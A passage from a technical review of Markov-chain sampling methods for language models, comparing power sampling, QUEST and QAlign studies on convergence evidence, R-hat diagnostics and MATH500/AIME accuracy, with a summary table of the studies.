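The same paper also approximates the power distribution without a chain, by fine-tuning a model to minimise KL(q‖π). Because Z is unknown, the paper can show that training brings the model closer to the target, but not how close it gets.

On MATH500, the fine-tuned version of one instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored higher than Power-SMC (78.4 percent against 76.9), but that of the other, Phi-3.5-mini, scored lower (43.6 against 46.6). The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into very short responses. The paper attributes this to the target, which favours short texts because they have higher probabilities. It argues that Power-SMC and best-of-n avoid the collapse because they do not converge.

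Suppose, for example, that the base model writes one bare answer once in 10,000 times and spreads the rest of its probability evenly over a million full solutions. At α = 4, the bare answer has a weight of 10^−16 and the full solutions together have 10^−18, so the bare answer has 99 percent of the probability under the power distribution. A chain that starts from a full solution can reach the bare answer only by cutting near the beginning and then generating this rare text.

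Karan and Du found that power sampling increased the average response length from 600 tokens for the base model to 679. This is consistent with a chain that has not reached the short texts its target favours, although the model they used, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, may not have the same preference for short texts. The fine-tuning result is not conclusive either, because minimising KL(q‖π) can produce a model that covers only part of the target.

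In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They used α = 4, 16 blocks, ten steps per block and a limit of 8,192 tokens, and ran the sampler eight times per problem. On MATH500, power sampling was 2.35 to 3.50 points more accurate than ordinary sampling for all three models tested. But the one model they examined more closely did not solve a wider range of problems with power sampling. In eight attempts, it solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, compared with 408 under ordinary sampling.

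Accuracy on AIME did not improve consistently. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it went from 10.00 to 9.58 percent on the 2024 problems and from 9.58 to 13.75 percent on the 2025 problems. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it fell on both sets. Each year has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 percent, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent.

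More repetition could mean that the chain has moved closer to its target, because the power distribution can favour loops for the same reason that it favours bare answers. Suppose the base model produces one particular loop once in 1,000 times and otherwise spreads its probability evenly over a billion ordinary continuations. At α = 4, the loop has a weight of 10^−12 and the ordinary continuations together have 10^−27. More repetition could also mean that the chain is stuck, since regenerating from a cut inside a loop usually produces more of the same loop. The repetition rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

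In the method's defense, the sampler had less opportunity to improve these long texts. If the 16 blocks divide the 8,192 tokens equally, each has 512 tokens instead of 192 but still gets only ten proposals. Karan and Du note that larger blocks need more steps.

### Useful without converging

The best defence of power sampling is that a user who wants correct answers does not need exact draws from the power distribution. Benchmark accuracy is measured directly, so Karan and Du's gains hold whether or not the chain converged. They call their algorithm approximate. If the exact target favours bare answers and loops, stopping early may even help.

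This defence is convincing for the accuracy results, but it redefines the method. If the chain stops before it converges, the distribution of its texts depends on the block size, the number of steps and the proposal temperature as well as on α. Running the chain for longer could then make the answers worse. Theorems about exact sampling, such as the one by Xiao and colleagues, also don't apply directly to its texts.

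Convergence matters more for QAlign because Faria and Smith use it to explain why more computation should keep helping, whereas best-of-n eventually selects texts that the reward model scores too highly. Their accuracy curves support the claim that more computation keeps helping, up to the number of samples they tested, but do not show that the chain had reached its target distribution.

### One chain or several

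*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains* (2026) judges convergence from the histogram of a single chain. It wrongly states that R-hat requires a known target, when R-hat needs only the chains' output.

Any test that compares a chain only with itself can fail to detect that the chain has missed part of the target. In the slower of the earlier four-text models, most 100-step chains that start at a text beginning with "a" never reach one beginning with "b". Histograms of such a chain's first and second halves will look much the same, although the chain has missed half of the target. A second chain that starts at a text beginning with "b" would reveal the problem.

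Dorman and colleagues used R-hat on a text sampler without knowing Z. Their threshold was lenient (see the section on R-hat), but it gave them a way to reject a run, which a plot of rising accuracy does not. Their texts were also short. If the cut points were chosen uniformly, 40,000 proposals on a 100-token text rewrote the first token about 400 times, compared with about twice in the earlier example of a QAlign run.

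The table shows what each study reports. For power sampling, each returned response comes from a separate chain.

| Study | Target | Steps per chain | Chains per prompt | Evidence reported | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST, Faria and colleagues | exp(r/β) | 128 | 1 | Average reward and its spread, number of acceptances | The chain moves towards a better distribution |
| QAlign, Faria and Smith | p·exp(r/β) | Up to 4,096 | 1 | Acceptance rate of about 50 percent, accuracy | The chain mixes well |
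| Karan and Du | p^α, usually α = 4 | 10 per block | 1 per response | Accuracy by number of steps, histograms of log-probability | Accuracy is roughly stable beyond 10 steps |
| Xiao and colleagues | p^α, α from 1 to 8 | 10 per block | Up to 12 | Acceptance rate, accuracy at 6 to 12 steps | 10 steps are sufficient |
| *A Critical Look at Power Sampling* | p^α | 400 | Not stated | Acceptance plots, traces of log-probability, hill climber | The chain does not converge in realistic runs |
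| Zhang and colleagues | p^α, α = 4 | 10 per block | 8 | Accuracy, problems solved, repetition, missing answers | No consistent gain on AIME |
| Dorman and colleagues | p reweighted by readability or log-probability | 40,000 per strength | Apparently 10 | R-hat, overlap between neighbouring strengths | Results use only strengths that pass R-hat |
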